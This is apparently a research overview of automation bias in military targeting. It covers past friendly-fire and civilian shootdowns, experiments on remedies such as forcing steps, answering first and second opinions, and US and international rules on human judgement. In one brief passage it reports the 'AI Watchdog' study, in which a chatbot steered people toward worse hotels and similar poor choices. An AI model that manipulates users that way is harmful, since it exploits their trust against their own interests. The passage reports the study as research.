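Warnings about overtrust in military machines often cite two almost opposite shootdowns. In the first, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* had correct data and acted against it. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. Its recordings showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter.

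Fogarty's report suggests that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data played a major part. One operator had linked the airliner to a military code that probably came from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. The crew interpreted what followed as an attack. The captain had under four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He also knew that an Iraqi aircraft had hit another US ship, the *Stark*, the year before and killed 37 sailors.

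The system's design was partly to blame. Its large displays did not make it obvious whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen. But the crew believed that the system's data supported them, so this was neither automation bias nor a considered refusal to trust the system.

The Patriot case fits overtrust much better. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed its two crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The US crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

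The crew could check very little in that time, and every sign available to them was consistent with the machine's mistake. When the battery sent a signal to check whether the Tornado was friendly, it got no reply, probably because the aircraft's identification transponder had failed. The battery also lacked much of its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States.

Even so, the inquiry listed training as a contributing factor. It found that the army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not prepared them well to recognise false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. Ten days after the crew fired, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded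 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army trained operators to trust the software.

The task force also pointed out that real threats had been rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main campaign, while Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles. If each sortie passed a battery once and the system mistook one in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms. Even if it also detected every real missile, only 18% of its alarms would be real, though a crew that had prepared for mass missile attacks would expect most of them to be.

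### What the laboratory leaves out

The drone and aircraft experiments measure how one person responds to one adviser. Operations usually involve many people, which should help if each of them checks. If three reviewers each independently catch half of all bad targets, only one in eight gets through. But reviewers who expect someone else to find the mistake may check less. If each catches only a fifth, about 51% of bad targets get through, slightly more than would get past one reviewer who catches half. According to The New York Times, "many officers" would have been responsible for verifying the data on Minab.

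It also isn't enough for someone to notice a mistake. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet after its crew mistook the jet for a Houthi cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A military lawyer noticed that the supposed missile was now marked as friendly, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, according to the Navy investigation cited in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*.

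The drone simulation also leaves out rules of engagement, which tell forces when they may fire. The Patriot crew had criteria for firing in self-defence, and the Tornado met them. In such a case, what the crew believes about the machine may matter less than how the criteria were written. Rules can also protect people from a bad recommendation, for instance by requiring evidence from a second source, but only if commanders enforce them even under time pressure.

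Commanders can also make it harder to hesitate. According to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, an average of over 340 a day. At that pace, someone who questions a target delays other people's work. Participants in the drone simulation could hold fire without explaining themselves to anyone, so they may have been freer to reject the robot's advice than a junior officer would be.

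Real operators have advantages over the participants, including training and colleagues to ask, and they may know the system's weaknesses. According to 2024 Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. An analyst who knew those figures would have good reason to keep their own answer in most disagreements with Maven. But the figures may not describe the current system, and identifying objects is a different task from checking whether a known building has become a school.

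No one can calculate a reversal rate for real operations from the incidents that become public, because journalists and investigators hear about strikes that went wrong more often than about officers who rejected bad recommendations. A famous exception is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of a US missile launch was false. Military records may contain many less dramatic cases, along with bad strikes that nobody recognised as mistakes.

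The experiments also assume that the person and the machine can disagree. At Minab, the officers and their software may have relied on the same outdated entry, in which case comparing their answers would not have revealed the error. Suppose that two independent sources each classify 95% of sites correctly, and that military and civilian sites are equally common. Of every 1,000 sites they both label military, about three will be civilian. If both sources copied one database that is right 95% of the time, they will always agree, and about 50 of every 1,000 sites they label military will be civilian.

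## What makes people less likely to follow bad advice, and what do military rules require?

People follow bad advice less often when they have to think about a problem before accepting an answer, and when they can check the answer against a source other than the machine. But the gains in experiments are modest, and people often lose part of them by rejecting good advice. Researchers have tested hardly any of these remedies on decisions to kill. Military rules call for human judgement and for training against automation bias, but they don't include a way to tell whether either has worked.

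### Forcing people to think

A cognitive forcing function is a step in a procedure that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) is the study most often cited for using cognitive forcing functions with AI. It showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly on 75% of questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, answer the question themselves first, or wait 30 seconds.

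| Share of answers that identified the right ingredient | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions the AI got right (estimate from the rows above) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

People followed the AI's wrong suggestions 64% of the time when they appeared straight away, and 48% of the time when there was a forcing step. The forcing steps undid less than half of the damage to accuracy, since people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right.

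Overall accuracy hardly changed. The estimates suggest that forcing steps raised accuracy by about 19 points on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest. If both effects stayed the same at every level of AI accuracy, forcing steps would improve overall accuracy with an AI that was right less than about 79% of the time and reduce it with a more accurate one. That threshold is rough because the 5-point loss is uncertain. The three forcing steps did not reliably differ from one another, so the experiment can't show which works best.

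Later results have been less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to a chatbot that steered them towards poor choices, such as a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings. They went along with it 72% of the time without help, and 54% when a brief warning appeared as the chatbot tried to manipulate them. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was 63%, which was not reliably better than with no help. The same paper cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which forcing steps failed to counteract a biased AI. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people assign to language models, cites evidence that such steps can even worsen automation bias.

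### Answering before the machine does

People who make a judgement before seeing an AI's advice have to examine the evidence without its influence. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo et al., 2024) reports experiments in which people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI. Its mistakes affected their judgements most when they saw its assessment before forming their own.

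But answering first is not enough to stop people from deferring. Participants in the drone simulation answered before the robot spoke, and they still gave way in most disagreements. They might have deferred more if the robot had spoken first, but the researchers did not test that.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports a more direct comparison. In its experiment, 86 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one block of trials they saw the AI's answer alongside the faces, and in another they answered first and saw it only if it contradicted theirs.

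When people comparing two faces answered first and the AI wrongly contradicted them, they kept their right answer 84% of the time. When it rightly contradicted them, they corrected their mistake about 59% of the time, judging by the published percentages. The students in the drone simulation kept only about 47% of their right answers, although their adviser was far less accurate. One possible reason for the difference is that the people comparing faces could look at them again.

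However, when people in the face-matching experiment answered before seeing the AI's answer, they ended up agreeing with about 38% of its wrong answers, compared with 28% when they saw its answer from the start. In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, people who answered first had already made the same mistake, so its answer gave them no reason to reconsider. The researchers found an advantage for answering first only when they left out these shared mistakes, which makes the comparison uneven. Each person also saw only three wrong AI answers per block, so these rates are uncertain.

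### Advice on request, or after a wait

In another experiment in the face-matching study, 80 people were no more accurate overall when they saw the AI's answer only on request than when it was always visible. Having to ask should lead people to rely on their own judgement when they feel sure, and they asked in about 27% of trials. They followed the AI more readily when they had asked, and made more mistakes when they had not asked and the AI was right.

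If an AI gives advice only on request, people will ask when they are unsure, which is also when they are most likely to defer to it. Participants in the drone study were generally unsure, so many would probably have asked the robot. This approach is also impossible if the software draws up the target list, because the operator sees its recommendation before seeing the target.

A forced delay is meant to give people time to form their own answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested a 30-second wait as one of three steps, but found no sign that it worked better than the other two. Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying both a period of deliberation and optional advice in life-or-death decisions, but have not tested either. Their participants already had unlimited time to decide, so a delay would probably have helped them little unless they could use it to re-examine the target.

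### Explanations and uncertainty

Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and concluded that explanations may make an AI more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions. People can take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Technical explanations are hard to check, and very simple ones can also mislead.

Explanations seem to work better when they make checking easy. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance only under certain conditions, and people found easy explanations most valuable when the task was hard. An incomplete explanation can also help, because the person has to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong and colleagues (2025) asked people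 to find the shortest path through a network or correct mistakes in a text. Partial explanations made them rely less on wrong suggestions.

Another option is for the AI to give information without a recommendation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, clinicians and members of the public read summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Recommendations from a biased AI influenced both groups, but flags that only described the situation did not.

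A military version might report that nobody had checked the record on a building for ten years, and leave the analyst to decide what that meant. But the warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike seem to have been like this, and commanders reportedly bypassed them.

The amount of detail in AI advice can also affect how carefully people check it. In a hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues (2023), which Romeo and Conti review, people checked less when the AI gave each candidate a single score than when it gave separate scores for education, skills and personality, but their decisions were not significantly worse. A single rating of how likely someone is to be a militant could also lead people to check less.

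Showing the AI's uncertainty has not helped much either. In the meal experiment, some participants also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure, but they did no better than those who saw only the explanation. In the face-matching study, 77 people could see the AI's similarity score for each pair of faces. The score didn't make them more accurate, whether it was always visible or available on request. Three earlier experiments cited in the study also found that such scores did not reduce reliance on wrong advice.

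The Israeli experiment is the closest test on lethal decisions. Extra detail removed soldiers' preference for human sources but did not necessarily improve their decisions.

### Practice with the machine's failures

People might trust a machine less if they saw it fail before they had to depend on it. But Aroyo and colleagues point out that people can keep overtrusting a machine because they don't notice its errors, or because they notice them and don't adjust. Practice can help people notice errors but may not get them to adjust. Some participants in the mock fire, for example, followed a robot that they had just watched get lost.

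Feedback seems to be an important part of practice. In the experiment with circles and ellipses, students who learned the right answer after every trial largely ignored an aid that guessed. Feedback about trust itself may be less useful. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2025) in which 160 students managed simulated uncrewed vehicles. Feedback meant to correct how much the students trusted the software did not help them recognise its wrong recommendations.

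Warnings have had mixed results. In the hiring experiment, people who knew the system could make errors checked its output more thoroughly. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning about possible mistakes made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. But the drone robot gave a similar warning, and participants still usually deferred to it. A general warning, like a disclosed error rate, does not indicate which answers to doubt.

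The Patriot inquiry gives a practical reason to train crews on false alarms, but it was not an experiment. A direct test would give some operators practice with a targeting aid's typical mistakes, give others the same amount of ordinary practice, and compare how many bad strikes each group approved.

### A second opinion

A second system can show a person where the first may be wrong. Suppose two systems are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 32 of every 100 targets, including 16 of the 20 that the first system gets wrong. Someone who examines every disagreement therefore has a chance to catch most of the first system's mistakes. But the first system is right about the other 16 targets, and the person may now get some of those wrong.

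This benefit disappears if both systems learned from the same faulty records. People may also find it harder to resist advice from several systems that agree than from one. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment in which people made 50 predictions with advice from several AIs, measured both their accuracy and how much pressure they felt to conform.

Designers could also build a system that always argues against the first recommendation. It would object to right and wrong answers alike, so its objections would not be evidence of a mistake, but they might make people think again. The cadets' shifts after opposite advice suggest that an opposing view can influence people, but people may simply follow whichever advice came last.

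*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a mistake made without AI when every source agreed. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were approaching Ramos's US Army Ranger platoon. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped, although he would still leave the decision to a person. The software could have flagged a contradiction only if one source had disagreed with the others.

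### Independent checking

Independent checking means looking at evidence that did not come from the machine. Romeo and Conti consider such checking the most promising place to intervene. In the hiring experiment, people who checked less showed more automation bias, but this is only a correlation, and people who check a lot may also be more careful in other ways. Making participants responsible for the outcome did not reliably reduce their bias, so accountability may achieve little unless checking is also practical.

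*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* uses the term "strong automation bias" for cases in which people know about contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. A requirement to check the machine's advice does nothing to prevent this, because a check is useful only if people act on the result.

Researchers could repeat the drone simulation and let half of the participants replay the photographs before the final decision. With this fairly simple change, they could measure how much the chance to check reduces deference to the AI in a simulated decision about whether to kill.

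### Time and lost good advice

A short delay takes little staff time. Early in the war with Iran, the US struck about 340 targets a day. At that pace, a 30-second wait for each target would take less than three hours of staff time a day, while a 30-minute independent review of each would take 170 hours.

Full reviews would use up much of the time the software is meant to save. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had over 2,000 support staff. If those 20 people had to do all the reviews, each would spend eight and a half hours a day on them. Commanders could reduce the load by striking fewer targets, adding reviewers or reserving full reviews for sites where civilians are likely to be present.

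People may also resist extra steps. Participants in the meal experiment preferred the simpler designs, and the forcing steps most helped people who already enjoyed demanding thought. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* suggests that professionals in high-stakes work may be more willing than ordinary consumers to accept extra steps. That may be true of analysts who have time, but they may be less willing when a commander is waiting.

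The other drawback is that people may reject good advice. If a remedy makes people less willing to follow a machine in general, they will reject more of its correct warnings that a target is civilian. Adding extra steps only to recommendations to strike could limit this harm. Some enemies would then escape, but people could follow a correct warning about civilians without extra steps. None of the experiments described here tested this design.

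### Would it be simpler to improve the machine?

If people will defer anyway, a more accurate machine can make their deference improve their accuracy. Under the earlier formula, if the students in the drone simulation had deferred just as often to a machine that was right 95% of the time, their accuracy would have risen by about 13 points instead of falling.

People check a reliable machine less, but its greater accuracy can still outweigh the lost checking. If a machine is wrong about 20% of targets and people catch half of its mistakes, 10% of targets end up with a wrong answer. If the machine is wrong about only 5% and people catch none of its mistakes, 5% end up with a wrong answer, although those mistakes may be harder to find.

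A more serious objection is that armed forces may not know how accurate a targeting system is. Holbrook and colleagues note that US drone strikes have killed hundreds of civilians according to official reports, but independent estimates reach the low thousands. If the official count is too low, a system trained on the same records may repeat past mistakes, and tests against those records will not reveal the problem.

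The problem is worse for judgements that are hard to check. Investigators can usually find out whether a building is a school, so developers can test software on buildings whose use is already known. It is much harder to establish whether a man killed in a strike was a militant, especially if nobody visits the site. Improving the software is therefore a good answer for judgements about buildings, but nobody may be able to tell whether it has become better at identifying militants.

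### What the rules ask of people

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not set a minimum amount of time, evidence or independence for that judgement. It applies to weapon systems, so software that only recommends a target to a person may fall outside it.

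The experiments show that a person's approval is weak evidence of judgement. Every participant in the drone task made the final decision, so a rule requiring only a human decision would have been met even when participants abandoned a right answer for a random one. A stricter rule could require operators to record their own assessment first and examine evidence from another source. Experiments provide some support for both steps, but not enough to say what level of judgement would be appropriate.

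The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is more specific about automation bias. It calls for states to train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what the systems can and can't do, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024.

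Showing that a course made people better at rejecting bad advice is much harder than showing that they attended it. The West Point cadets followed less bad advice than civilians, but their training may not have been the reason. At present, the most defensible way to meet this requirement is probably to let people practise on realistic cases, with feedback and examples of the machine's typical failures. Armed forces would still need to test whether the practice worked.

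A United Nations group of government experts has been negotiating over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's provisional text of May 2025 included measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

The experiments offer more guidance on detection than on the other demands. An armed force could mix targets with known answers into training, give operators some wrong recommendations, and record their answers before and after the advice. It should count both the bad advice they accept and the good advice they reject, because otherwise an operator who rejected all advice would look perfect. If operators wrongly accepted 10 out of 100 independent bad recommendations, the true rate would probably be between about 4% and 16%, so each unit would need a fairly large number of test cases.
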